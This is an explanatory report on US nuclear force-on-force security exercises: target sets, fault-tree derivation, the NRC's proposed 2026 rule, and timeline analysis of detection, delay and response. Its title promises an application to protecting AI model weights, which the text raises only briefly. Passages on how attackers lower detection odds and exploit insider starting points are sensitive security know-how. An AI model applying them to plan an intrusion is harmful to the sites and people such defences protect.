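# Target Sets and Failure Criteria in Nuclear Force-on-Force Exercises, and Their Use for Protecting AI Model Weights

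## What is a force-on-force exercise at a nuclear plant?

A force-on-force exercise is a mock armed attack on a nuclear site, fought with simulated weapons, that tests whether the site's security force could stop a real one. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants, leads one at each operating power plant every three years, as the Atomic Energy Act requires. NRC inspectors plan the attack, a trained team called the mock adversary force carries it out, and the company that holds the plant's license (the licensee) defends the plant. The defenders lose if the attackers succeed in a simulated disabling of every piece of equipment in a group of safety equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the used fuel stored at the plant.

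This way of defining failure is also relevant to companies that train advanced AI models and need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who tests that protection must decide what an intruder has to achieve before the defense has failed. The answer is less obvious for weights than for a pump, because a thief can copy weights without removing them.

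The NRC has run force-on-force inspections since 1991. Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, each plant had one about every eight years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The agency then suspended the program because plant guards were already on their highest alert and its own security staff were busy in its emergency response centers, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. It ran tabletop drills at seven sites in the summer of 2002 and resumed live exercises as a pilot in 2003. Evaluated inspections began in November 2004, on a three-year cycle and against a tougher assumed attacker. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to stop leading the exercises and instead observe one that the licensee conducts.

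### The attacker that a plant must be able to defeat

The NRC defines in advance the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The agency's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes this threat as a set of adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms and tactics. The NRC reassesses it periodically and revises it when it sees the need. Power plants must defend against a design basis threat of radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium must also defend against a design basis threat of theft.

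A licensee must be able to defeat any attack up to the level of the design basis threat, and inspectors may not use a stronger attack in an exercise. If they do, the licensee can object. When the NRC considered whether any exercise can fully prepare a plant for a real terrorist attack, it said that a good security program, with training and periodic exercises, should prepare a licensee for an attack *equivalent to the design basis threat*. Good results are therefore much stronger evidence that a plant can defeat an attacker of that size and skill than that it can defeat a larger or better equipped one.

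The licensee prepares a protective strategy, which is its plan for stopping this attacker with barriers, sensors, defensive positions and armed responders. The NRC requires the plant's physical protection program to detect intruders, assess what they are, interdict them (get armed responders in their way) and neutralize them (stop them for good). The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule of June 2026, would keep these four functions but drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site that was then in force. Each licensee would instead work out how many responders its own strategy needs. A licensee could also rely partly on police or other armed responders from outside the plant, or wholly on them if the Commission approved beforehand.

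### Why attackers would go after cooling equipment

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. This heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and still around half a percent a day later. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts, and the cooling systems have to remove it without a long break. If they fail, the water around the fuel boils off and leaves the fuel rods, which are metal tubes filled with uranium pellets, partly surrounded by steam. The rods overheat, and their metal reacts with the steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. The tubes split, and eventually the fuel melts. Radioactive gases and particles escape from the fuel and, if the outer barriers also fail, from the plant.

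Used fuel also gives off heat, though less as it ages. Licensees first keep it in a deep pool of water, which cools the rods and shields people from their radiation. An attacker who drains the pool exposes the fuel.

A saboteur can damage the reactor core without touching it by disabling the means of cooling it, such as pumps, valves, electrical supplies and the people who operate them. A plant has more than one of most of these, so losing a single pump would normally change little, and attackers need to disable a combination. The NRC calls the smallest combination whose loss would lead to fuel damage a target set, and each exercise scenario is built around one. The damage takes some time to occur after the equipment is lost, and operators may still find another way to get water to the core before then.

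### Who takes part

Before 2001, plant operators assembled their own mock attack teams, often from their own guards, guards from other companies and members of state police tactical teams. The NRC found that this mixture made the exercises inconsistent. It now requires a mock attack force trained to NRC standards for fitness, team tactics, planning, firearms and simulation equipment.

Two standing teams currently play the attackers in NRC-led exercises at power reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, manages the Composite Adversary Force. Two power companies, Entergy and NextEra, manage the Joint Composite Adversary Force. Since 2019, a licensee has also been able to field its own adversary force if NRC staff approve it. NRC staff describe these arrangements in *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program*, an enclosure to their early 2026 paper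 for the agency's commissioners.

The industry thus manages the mock attackers who test its own plants, and the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to mitigate this conflict of interest. NRC staff point to three measures: the adversary force is independent of the site's guards, the agency supplies standardized simulation equipment, and the agency develops the scenarios with little involvement from the licensee. Inspectors, together with advisers from US Special Operations Command, also oversee the adversary force's preparation.

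According to the NRC, these active-duty advisers help the inspectors develop scenarios, give the attackers expert technical advice, help evaluate the site's forces and systems, and independently evaluate how well the attackers performed. That last task is important because a weak attack would make any defense look strong. The advisers also coach the attackers they evaluate, which is slightly awkward, but their employer has no stake in the plant.

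The licensee organizes much of the exercise. It briefs the inspectors on its protective strategy, prepares the exercise documents, and provides enough guards to defend the plant in the exercise while others maintain its actual security.

### One inspection, step by step

For an inspection in 2026, inspectors prepare in their offices and then spend two separate weeks at the plant, which the NRC calls planning week and exercise week.

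During the planning week, inspectors read the written protective strategy and tour the site. Travis Leach of the NRC explains in *NRC Overview of Security Training Programs at Nuclear Power Reactor Sites* that the tour helps them identify possible targets, the routes attackers might take to them, and anything that would make an exercise hard to control. The inspectors also run tabletop drills, in which NRC security and operations specialists use a model of the plant to test the defense against a series of simulated attacks. They examine how many defenders there are, where they take up position and what each of them does. The participants also discuss what local, state and federal police and emergency officials would do.

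The inspectors use this information to find where the defense seems weakest, and they write scenarios that target those points. They can see the defenders' plan, so the attack is probably based on better information than most outsiders could gather. At the end of the week, they give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, which turns them into detailed mission narratives. The inspection team approves the narratives and passes them to the licensee.

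The two visits are two weeks apart. The NRC will extend this to three weeks from 2027, following feedback from outside the agency. During this time, the attackers develop and rehearse their mission. The licensee prepares the working documents for running the exercise, which the NRC calls event and controller matrices, and decides how to simulate actions that nobody can carry out for real at a working power plant, such as setting off explosives. The licensee may also challenge the scenario at this stage if it thinks some part is unrealistic, goes beyond the design basis threat or lacks detail.

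This right to object makes the exercise plan less secret. In a January 2013 blog post, the NRC described the night's target set as a closely guarded secret, known only to the attackers and the inspection team. Under the 2026 procedure, some of the licensee's staff receive the mission narrative weeks ahead because they need it to prepare or challenge the exercise. The exercise can surprise the guards only if those colleagues keep the plan from them.

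The NRC tells the licensee the date of the inspection in advance, for safety and because the licensee must staff two complete guard forces. One takes part in the exercise while the other protects the plant with real weapons. The NRC notes that the licensee must do this without raising overtime to unacceptable levels, which was one reason it gave for not holding exercises in the strained months after September 2001.

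During exercise week, the attackers carry out their missions, normally two per inspection. Both sides use weapons that fire blanks and carry lasers. These are part of the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES), which records hits and misses. The NRC obtains the equipment through an agreement with the Department of Energy, whose standard governs its testing, maintenance and calibration. The NRC looked into letting licensees use their own sets, but its staff concluded that these varied too much in safety and capability, and the industry preferred to keep using the NRC's.

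Controllers watch over the mock battle, which is fought with lasers. According to Leach, controllers in the exercises that licensees run for themselves help to design scenarios, simulate threats and oversee the action. Their primary duty is to keep the exercise safe and its result sound. If controllers make serious mistakes in an NRC-led exercise, the inspectors may be unable to tell which side would have won, and must then record the outcome as indeterminate.

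The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security may take part, and the NRC invites state representatives and local police to participate or observe. Afterwards the licensee critiques the exercise, and the inspectors evaluate both the critique and the simulated fighting. They check that the licensee has identified any deficiencies and entered them in its program for correcting problems, and they end the inspection by assessing whether the protective strategy was effective. The NRC wrote in 2013 that when an exercise exposed a deficiency, its inspectors stayed on site until the plant had put compensatory measures in place.

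### The exercises that licensees run themselves

Licensees also hold their own exercises, separate from the NRC's. Each licensee must conduct at least one fully integrated exercise a year, which includes reactor operations, emergency staff and outside bodies such as the local police. Every member of its security organization must normally take part in a full-scale exercise at least once a year, and must take part in smaller tactical drills every quarter. Some of these drills are tabletop exercises, some measure how long responders take to reach their positions, and others pit a few responders against part of a mock adversary force.

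Leach reports that NRC guidance recommends a fitness standard for the people who play the attackers in these licensee-run exercises. After a physician's examination, they should be able to run a mile in eight and a half minutes or less, and a 40-yard dash from a prone position in eight seconds or less. This is a modest standard for people standing in for highly motivated and skilled attackers, but it is only the entry requirement. They then train in tactics, explosives and barriers.

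In 2014 the NRC cut the number of exercises it leads at each inspection from three to two, and its inspectors have since also observed one of the licensee's own. The NRC staff do not apply any of the three measures against conflicts of interest to these observed exercises. The licensee finds the attackers, supplies the equipment and writes the scenario. The NRC's proposed rule of June 2026 would keep the annual integrated exercise, reduce the drills from four a year to two, and require each guard to take part in a full exercise once every three years.

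### What the public can and cannot read

The NRC treats the details of force-on-force inspections as Safeguards Information, a category of unclassified security information that the Atomic Energy Act protects from disclosure. It withholds Inspection Procedure 71130.03, which its inspectors follow when they run an exercise at a power plant, and Regulatory Guide 5.81, its guidance to licensees on identifying target sets. It also does not announce in advance which plants it will inspect or when.

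The regulations are public, as are proposed changes to them, many of the staff's papers to the Commission and one version of the annual report to Congress. That version defines a target set, explains each possible exercise outcome and gives the number of exercises that ended in each. A second, nonpublic enclosure contains the details of individual findings. The NRC says it withholds the details of more serious security findings so that possible adversaries do not learn of a plant's vulnerabilities.

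That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it limits what an outsider can check. The public figures show how often the defenders succeeded, but not how many attackers they faced, which equipment the attackers were after or how close they came to it. The NRC does sometimes name individual plants. In its report on 2025, it says it could not complete the inspection at River Bend that year because of a lapse in federal funding and an unplanned outage at the plant, and finished it in the first quarter of 2026.

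## What is a target set, and what loss does it stand for?

The NRC defines a target set in full in its *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), a chapter of its inspection manual that took effect in January 2026. A target set is the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose complete loss would probably cause significant core damage, or would drain the water from spent fuel and leave it exposed, "barring extraordinary actions by plant operators". The result of an exercise can depend on any part of this definition.

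### The definition in detail

Because a target set is a minimum combination, the fuel should survive if the attackers disable all but one of its elements. The defenders have then succeeded, even if much of the plant is destroyed. An error in the set can therefore distort the result in either direction. If the licensee lists a pump that could not keep the fuel cool, the guards can pass the exercise by saving that pump, even though the core would have melted. They can also fail when the core would have survived, because the licensee left out a pump that could have cooled the fuel.

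Equipment counts as lost when it cannot perform its safety function. Attackers can cause this without destroying the equipment, by cutting its power, shutting a valve or interfering with its controls. An operator action counts as lost when nobody can carry it out, for instance because the attackers have killed the operator or hold the room with the controls.

For the reactor, the damage has to be serious. The NRC's examples are destruction of the core and melting that has gone past its first stage and spread beyond one spot. A few split fuel rods would not be enough. For spent fuel, the defenders have failed once the pool loses its water and the fuel is exposed, even if the fuel never overheats. Radioactive material does not have to leave the building in either case.

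The phrase about extraordinary actions limits how far a licensee may rely on its operators. A licensee cannot remove a set from its list on the grounds that a crew might improvise, as workers did at Fukushima in 2011 when they used fire engines to pump seawater into the damaged reactors. It can count an action that it has planned and prepared for, and that action then becomes another element of the set that the attackers must defeat.

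### What the regulation requires

Paragraph (f) of 10 CFR 73.55, the NRC's regulation on protecting power reactors, currently gives licensees four duties concerning target sets. A licensee must document how it identifies target sets, including the analyses it uses to group equipment into them. It must consider cyberattacks. It must identify any elements outside the plant's protected area (the fenced inner part of the site) or its vital areas (the locked areas inside that), and account for them in its protective strategy. It must track changes to the equipment, so that moving a pump leads to a change in the strategy and, where necessary, in the target sets.

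These duties mostly concern process, and the methods for deciding what belongs in a set are in the nonpublic Regulatory Guide 5.81. The NRC's proposed rule of June 2026 would move some of the substance into the public regulation. It would define a target set, which so far only guidance has done, and require licensees to identify "complete and accurate" target sets without assuming that their guards will succeed. A licensee that left out a set because it expected its guards to keep attackers from reaching the last pump would be assuming what an exercise is meant to test.

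Completeness matters because guards plan their defense around the listed target sets. If the analysis misses a combination, attackers could complete it even if the guards successfully protect the listed sets. The NRC grades mistakes in target sets under its ordinary procedure for security findings, separately from the guards' performance in an exercise.

### Deriving target sets from a fault tree

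A hypothetical plant has two pumps, A and B, and two power supplies, P and Q. Either supply can run either pump, and one running pump is enough to cool the core. The plant can therefore cool the core as long as (A or B) and (P or Q) are working.

To find out how this plant can fail, an analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it. Here the unwanted event is the loss of cooling. It happens if the plant has no pump or if it has no power, and the analyst joins these two branches with an "or" because either is enough. The plant has no pump only if it loses both A and B, and no power only if it loses both P and Q, so the analyst joins each of these pairs with an "and". The result is:

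loss of cooling = (A lost and B lost) or (P lost and Q lost)

Each bracket is a minimal cut set, a group of failures just large enough to cause the unwanted event. This plant has two, {A, B} and {P, Q}, and if losing cooling will probably melt the core, these are its target sets. Each of the four parts can be working or lost, which makes 16 combinations. Cooling fails in seven of them, but five of those, such as {A, B, P}, include more losses than the attackers need.

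The number of parts that the attackers destroy is a poor guide to whether they have won. Destroying A and P leaves B running on Q, but destroying A and B, the same number of parts, leaves the core without cooling.

The guards have to save at least one element of every set. In this plant, that means one pump (A or B) and one power supply (P or Q). If they all defend the pumps, they lose the plant to attackers who go for the power supplies. An exercise tests only part of this, because the attackers go after one selected set and the guards win by saving any one element of it. In a real attack, the guards would have to save an element of whichever set the attackers chose.

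Safety engineers use the same trees to study accidents, but they usually focus on the failures most likely to happen by chance. If each pump had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of order at any given moment, and the two failed independently, the chance of both being out of order at once would be one in a million. An engineer might reasonably treat that as a small risk, but the calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose to destroy both pumps on the same night.

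### Adding an operator action

Suppose that the operators of the invented plant have another way to cool the core, which needs none of the four parts. They can start a diesel-driven pump that draws on its own tank of water. Call this action R. The attackers now have to prevent R as well as stop the normal cooling:

core damage = [(A lost and B lost) or (P lost and Q lost)] and R lost

Multiplying this out gives two larger target sets, {A, B, R} and {P, Q, R}. R is in both, so defenders who can be sure of keeping R do not need to save anything else. Even if they lost both pumps and both power supplies, the core would still have water. They could also ignore R and save one pump and one supply, as before.

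This is why operator actions are attractive to a licensee. Its guards had to defend at least two things before it credited R, and now they can concentrate on one.

The advantage depends on R being independent of the other elements. Suppose the pump for R runs on electricity from supply P instead of diesel. Destroying P then also stops R, so attackers who destroy P and Q remove both the normal cooling and the backup. The target sets become {P, Q}, {A, B, P} and {A, B, R}, and protecting R alone is no longer enough.

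| Assumption about the invented plant | Target sets | Smallest groups that are enough to protect |
|---|---|---|
| No operator action | {A, B} and {P, Q} | One pump and one power supply |
| Independent action R | {A, B, R} and {P, Q, R} | R alone, or one pump and one power supply |
| Action R depends on supply P | {P, Q}, {A, B, P} and {A, B, R} | P and R, or one pump and one power supply |

An analyst who missed the cable between P and the backup pump would use the second row when the third row was correct. The guards might then give up both power supplies to hold R, and the core would melt even though they still held R.

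Even an independent R needs a crew, the diesel pump and a connection to the reactor, and the attackers can defeat it by taking out any one of these. Protecting R alone therefore means protecting all three, along with the route the crew takes to the pump and the connection.

### When a licensee may count on an operator

The NRC's proposed rule would codify six conditions for crediting a preventive operator action as part of a target set. The operators must have enough time to carry it out. Heat, smoke, flooding or other hazards at the location must not prevent them from finishing it. The attackers must be unable to interfere. All the equipment must be available, set aside for the purpose, in position and maintained. The plant must have an approved procedure for that specific task, and its operators must stay trained in it.

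A licensee can arrange most of these conditions before any attack, and an inspector can check them. Time and interference are harder to arrange and check in advance because they depend on how the attack goes. Suppose the core of the invented plant would begin to melt 90 minutes after it lost cooling, and the crew needs 30 minutes to start the diesel pump. The crew must then be able to begin work by the 60th minute. If attackers still control the pump room at the 70th minute, the licensee cannot count on R, however good its procedures are.

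The proposed rule would make one exception to the ban on assuming that the guards will succeed. A licensee could count the delay that its guards impose on the attackers when it decides whether operators would have time to act. This is sensible, since guards who are shooting at intruders do slow them down, but it brings back some of the circularity that the ban was meant to remove. If the guards delay the attackers for less time than the analysis assumed, R may become impossible during the attack, and the target set {A, B, R} would shrink to {A, B} while the defenders were still relying on R.

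### Sets that the assumed attacker could not complete

A fault tree contains every combination of failures that would damage the fuel, including some that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause. For example, one element of a combination may sit behind concrete too thick to breach with the explosives the assumed attackers can carry. The licensee does not have to defend that combination with guards, because the concrete already protects one of its elements.

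The NRC's proposed rule would formalize this screening with the term "achievable target set", which has three conditions:

1. The attackers of the design basis threat are capable of destroying the elements, compromising them or stopping them from working.
2. Once the attackers can no longer interfere, the plant cannot mitigate the damage before a release of radioactive material exceeds set dose values.
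3. If the attackers defeat the set, the plant cannot then avoid exceeding those values.

The second condition could remove many sets, because it gives operators credit for what they can do after the fighting is over. If the guards defeat the attackers in half an hour and the release would take eight hours to develop, the operators have seven and a half hours to try to prevent it. The condition would remove more sets for a reactor that heats up slowly than for one that heats up fast.

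The result of the screening would determine how much security a plant must have. If a licensee showed, without relying on active measures such as operators, alarms or armed guards, that its plant had no achievable target sets, the NRC would exempt it from the rest of 73.55, including the requirement for armed responders, and from having to give its staff psychological assessments. Rules on matters such as cybersecurity and drug testing would still apply. If the licensee could show this only by relying on active measures, it would have to ensure that those measures would work during an attack, and could limit its security program to that. A plant with achievable target sets would need the full program. The NRC expects these alternatives to be useful mostly for new designs that use a coolant other than ordinary water and have built-in security features.

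An exemption of this kind would rest entirely on analysis, because a plant with no armed responders has nobody to test in a mock attack. The public cannot check that analysis because the details of the design basis threat are secret. If the NRC revised the threat, for example by deciding that attackers might carry more explosives, a target set that a licensee had screened out could become achievable again without any change at the plant.

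### Target sets and vital areas

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues security guidance to governments, addresses the same problem by identifying areas to protect. Its guidance defines a vital area as one inside the protected area that contains equipment, systems, devices or nuclear material whose sabotage could directly or indirectly lead to high radiological consequences. The guidance leaves each country to decide which consequences are unacceptable.

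The IAEA's method for identifying vital areas also starts from a logic model such as a fault tree. The analyst replaces each piece of equipment with the room that contains it, which shows which combinations of rooms attackers would have to enter. The analyst then finds the smallest groups of rooms whose protection would defeat every combination. The operator chooses one of these groups as the vital areas, considering factors such as cost and the effect on plant safety.

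In the invented plant, the layout can change how many rooms the attackers have to enter. Suppose that pump A and supply P are in one room, pump B and supply Q are in a second, and everything needed for R is in a third. The attackers then have to enter all three rooms to complete either {A, B, R} or {P, Q, R}, so the defenders win if they hold any one of them. If both pumps are in the first room and both supplies are in the second, the attackers need only the third room and one of the others, so the defenders must hold either the third room or both of the others. If A, B and R were all in the same room, one successful break-in would be enough to melt the core, even though the equipment and the target sets would be the same.

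A target set is what the attackers must disable, and a vital area is where the defenders have chosen to put locks and barriers. US plants use both. The NRC's proposed rule would still require anyone trying to reach vital equipment to pass at least two physical barriers, and would still treat the control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station as vital areas. But the agency notes that licensees now organize their defense around target sets, which may include equipment that is not classed as vital. It has asked the public whether it should revise the term "vital areas" for power reactors or drop it.

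Dropping the term would remove some duplication, but it could also remove a simple safeguard, because a locked area protects everything inside it, including important equipment that the target set analysis missed.

### Core damage or public dose

All of these derivations need an end state, the loss at the top of the fault tree. Under the current regulation, a plant's physical protection program must prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. The NRC's proposed rule would instead require the program to prevent a release of radioactive material, from any source, that exceeds dose values the agency already uses to judge whether a reactor's design and site are acceptable. The definition of a target set would change in the same way.

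For most existing plants, those values are 25 rem for a person at the edge of the exclusion area (the land around the reactor where the licensee controls access) during any two hours after the release begins, and 25 rem for a person further out for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The NRC's normal limit for people who work with radiation is 5 rem a year. According to a note in the regulation, 25 rem is a reference value for evaluating designs and does not imply an acceptable emergency dose to the public.

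The new end state would cover releases from any source, including tanks and waste stores as well as the core and spent fuel, but damage to the core would no longer be enough to reach it. Suppose the invented plant has a containment building around its reactor, and a cooling system K keeps the building intact even if the core melts. If a working K keeps the release below the dose values, the target sets grow to {A, B, R, K} and {P, Q, R, K}. The guards can then lose everything except K and still meet the objective, even though the core has melted inside the building.

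The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows that a reactor can reach one end state without coming close to the other. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building held. The NRC estimates that the largest dose anyone at the edge of the site could have received was less than 0.1 rem, which is less than 1/250 of the reference value. If saboteurs had caused the same damage, the present criterion would count their attack as a success, but the proposed one would not.

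The NRC's main reason for the change is that the term "core damage" does not fit every reactor. In some new designs the fuel is dissolved in a liquid, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has melted. A dose limit applies to any design. The agency says existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage, and would not have to change their security programs. The wider purpose, according to the press release *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), is to concentrate on credible risks and remove unnecessary burdens while keeping strong protection. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump had told the agency to revise its reactor security rules along these lines.

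The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime advocate of stronger nuclear security, objected on the day the NRC announced the proposal. Its statement, *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), warns that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that severely damage a plant and release more radiation than escaped at Three Mile Island. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, called it the height of irresponsibility to treat such attacks as acceptable. He believes the rule is clearly meant to save reactor owners money on security. He also objects to letting plants rely on local police, who have other duties and might arrive late. The group welcomes one part of the proposal, which would tighten protection against theft of certain reactor fuels.

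Lyman is right about what the new objective would permit, but the comparison with Three Mile Island makes it sound worse than it might be, because so little radiation escaped there that a release could be many times larger and still fall below the dose values. The stronger argument against the change is that it removes a safety margin. At present, a plant that fails to protect its core still has its containment building between the molten fuel and the public. If the licensee counts the containment as part of the target set, it is no longer an extra margin. The calculation also becomes harder, because the analyst must predict how the building will perform during an attack with explosives and how much radiation will reach someone outside, and the public would discover an error only during the release.

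The NRC would let owners of existing plants keep their current programs or adopt the new alternatives where their analysis supports doing so. The agency estimates that the whole rule, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. It expects to save less than $7 million itself. It gives no separate figure for the change of end state, so the estimate does not show how many owners would use a dose criterion to defend less equipment.

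The NRC itself questions the case based on new reactors. Section 73.100 of its rules already offers a flexible objective for advanced reactors, and the same proposal would open that section to more applicants, so the agency asks whether changing 73.55 would benefit future licensees at all. If it would not, the new end state would mainly affect plants with conventional cores, for which "core damage" is a usable term.

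The NRC announced the proposal on June 23, 2026, published it three days later and accepted comments until July 27. Its staff explained the rule at an online public meeting in mid-July, according to Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). The rule still appeared to be a proposal in early October. The NRC had just finalized a different rule, on reusing government test data in license applications, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. If adopted on the proposed timetable, the security rule will take effect 30 days after publication, and licensees will have 180 days from publication to comply. Until then, significant core damage and the exposure of spent fuel remain the losses a target set stands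 for.

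## How do attack and response times decide the outcome?

To save an element of a target set, the guards must notice the attack, get enough armed responders to the attackers before they finish, and then win the fight. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons work, developed a method for estimating how likely a site is to do all three. It compares the time the attackers still need to finish after being detected with the time the responders take to reach them.

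The NRC has passed this work on to the industry for decades. In 1978 it sent Sandia's handbooks to the owners of dozens of existing and planned plants. James Miller, the official who sent them, wrote in *The Barrier Technology Handbook* that one of them described a way to compare how effective different designs are. Sandia later turned its methods into a general procedure, the Design and Evaluation Process Outline. NRC analysts who inspect target sets must take an introductory course in it, according to the NRC's *Security Risk Analyst Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023).

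### Detection, delay and response

The method divides the defense into detection, delay and response. Detection means a sensor or a guard notices something and someone then confirms it is an attack. An alarm that nobody checks does not count as detection, and the time an operator spends looking at a camera picture reduces the time the responders have. Delay is anything that slows the attackers, such as walls, locks and distance. Response is the movement of armed guards to a place where they can fight the attackers.

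Delay helps the defenders only after detection. If attackers need ten minutes to cut through a wall and a sensor detects them as they start, the responders have ten minutes to act before the attackers get through. If nobody notices the cutting, the responders gain no time. Designers therefore try to put sensors far out and the strongest barriers close to the target. A wall without a sensor may still deter some attackers, or force them to carry heavier tools and make more noise, but the calculation counts the noise as a higher chance of detection and adds no time.

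The critical detection point is the last point on the attackers' path where detection still leaves the responders enough time to arrive before the attackers finish. Sensors beyond it can show the guards where the attackers are, but a response first triggered by them would arrive too late.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an attack has five steps, each with a sensor at its start, and the responders need 200 seconds to arrive after an alarm. The real figures for any plant are secret.

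| Step | Duration (seconds) | Time left at the start (seconds) | Chance of detection | Can responders arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 360 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 330 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 90 | 270 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 120 | 180 | 0.5 | No |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 0.9 | No |

The attack takes 360 seconds, and the responders must get the alarm within the first 160 to arrive in time. The last sensor that the attackers pass before then is at the start of step 3, 90 seconds in, which makes it the critical detection point. The sensor at step 5 is the best on the site, but it detects the attackers too late for the responders to stop them.

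The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one of the three useful sensors detects the attackers. It is easiest to calculate from the chance that all three miss them:

interruption = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 1 − 0.04 = 0.96

The responders still have to win. If they stop the attackers in 80 percent of the fights they reach in time, the probability of neutralization is 0.8, and the effectiveness of the whole system is the product of the two:

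effectiveness = interruption × neutralization = 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768

About 23 out of 100 such attacks would succeed. The responders would arrive too late in four of them, and would arrive in time but lose in the other 19.

An owner can use this arithmetic to compare ways of improving the site:

| Change | Interruption | Neutralization | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.768 |
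| Step 1 takes 100 seconds longer | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.768 |
| Step 4 takes 30 seconds longer | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.784 |
| Response takes 280 seconds | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.640 |
| Responders win 90 percent of fights | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.864 |

A stronger barrier at step 1 makes no difference, because an alarm there already gave the responders plenty of time. A much smaller delay at step 4 makes that step's sensor useful, because responders can then arrive in time after its alarm. Better training or more responders would help more than either change, since this site's defense fails mostly when responders lose the fight. The calculation is more reliable for comparing options than for forecasting outcomes, because errors in the inputs often affect all the options similarly.

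The example covers only one route. Attackers who have studied the site will choose the route that suits them best, so an analyst has to repeat the calculation for every plausible route and judge the site by the lowest result.

### When the attackers need more than one thing

Sandia's timeline ends when the attackers finish, which at a reactor means disabling the last element of a target set. Suppose the five steps end with the destruction of one pump, but the target set contains two, and the attackers need another 150 seconds to reach and destroy the second. At the start of step 5 they would still need 210 seconds, so all five sensors can now give warning in time, and the probability of interruption rises to 0.998. Placing the elements of a target set far apart can therefore delay attackers as effectively as building a wall.

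The attackers can avoid this by splitting into two teams and going for both pumps at once. If each team needs 360 seconds, the probability of interruption falls back to 0.96. But each team is smaller and probably easier to beat, so the time the attackers save may be offset by a lower chance of winning the fight. Multiplying the probabilities of interruption and neutralization accounts for this tradeoff only if the analyst re-estimates neutralization for each plan of attack.

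### Interruption and neutralization

The probability of interruption is easier to estimate than the probability of neutralization because engineers can measure much of what it depends on. They can time how long it takes to cut through a sample of a wall, walk past a sensor a hundred times, and time the guards as they run to their positions. They can't run repeated trials of a real gunfight, so analysts estimate neutralization from computer simulations, tabletop drills, expert judgment and mock attacks, all of which depend on assumptions about how people behave under fire.

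Interruption also requires enough responders. One guard who reaches a whole team of attackers after 90 seconds has not usefully interrupted them, so the response time that matters is how long a group able to fight takes to assemble.

Using a single figure for neutralization also hides how much the outcome depends on early detection. In the example, the attackers set off their first alarm at step 1 in 50 percent of attacks, at step 2 in 30 percent and at step 3 in 16 percent. The responders arrive with 160 seconds to spare after an alarm at step 1, but only 70 after one at step 3. They might win 90 percent of the fights that follow a first alarm at step 1, 80 percent after step 2 and 50 percent after step 3. The overall effectiveness would be 0.77, almost the same as before, even though the responders would lose half the fights when the first alarm came at step 3.

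The NRC's requirement that plants detect, assess, interdict and neutralize threats follows the same sequence. A mock attack tests all four together, so a defeat alone does not show whether a sensor failed, the responders were slow or they shot badly.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently. If fog, a power cut or a distracted alarm operator affects all of them, the chance that they all miss the attackers is much higher than 4 percent. In the worst case, any attackers who get past the sensor at step 3 also get past the others. Interruption would then be only 0.8, the figure for the best useful sensor alone, and effectiveness would fall to 0.64.

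The example also assumes that every alarm reaches the responders. If all alarms go over one radio network that works 95 percent of the time, the probability of interruption falls to 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.91. More sensors would not fix this, because they would use the same network.

Response time varies too. If the responders take 280 seconds in a quarter of attacks because they have to go around a locked gate, the sensor at step 3 is too late in those attacks, and the probability of interruption averages 0.92. An analyst who put the average response time, 220 seconds, into the formula would get 0.96 and miss the problem. One of Sandia's early computer models, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, accounts for this variation by giving each time a range as well as an average. It also includes the chance that the guards communicate successfully.

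Attackers can lower the chance of detection by moving stealthily, for instance by crawling past a sensor instead of running. This takes longer, but the extra time doesn't hurt them while they are undetected. Their best plan is to move stealthily up to the critical detection point and as fast as possible after it. If they halved the chance of detection at each of the three useful sensors, the probability of interruption would fall from 0.96 to about 0.69.

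Deceit works on people more than on sensors. A guard may watch attackers on camera and see nothing to report because they have a forged pass or wear a delivery company's uniform. A detection probability measured against someone climbing a fence does not apply to them.

The method works least well against insiders because they can start partway along the timeline. A worker with a valid pass who begins at step 4 needs only 180 seconds, less than the responders need, so the probability of interruption is zero however good the guards are. An insider may also spread the work over several weeks, leaving no continuous attack to time. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) rates the probability that one person causes a radioactive release as low, though the consequences could be high if the person knows the plant's systems well. Licensees defend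 against insiders mainly before an attack begins, by investigating people's backgrounds, assessing them psychologically and watching their behavior before and after granting them unescorted access.

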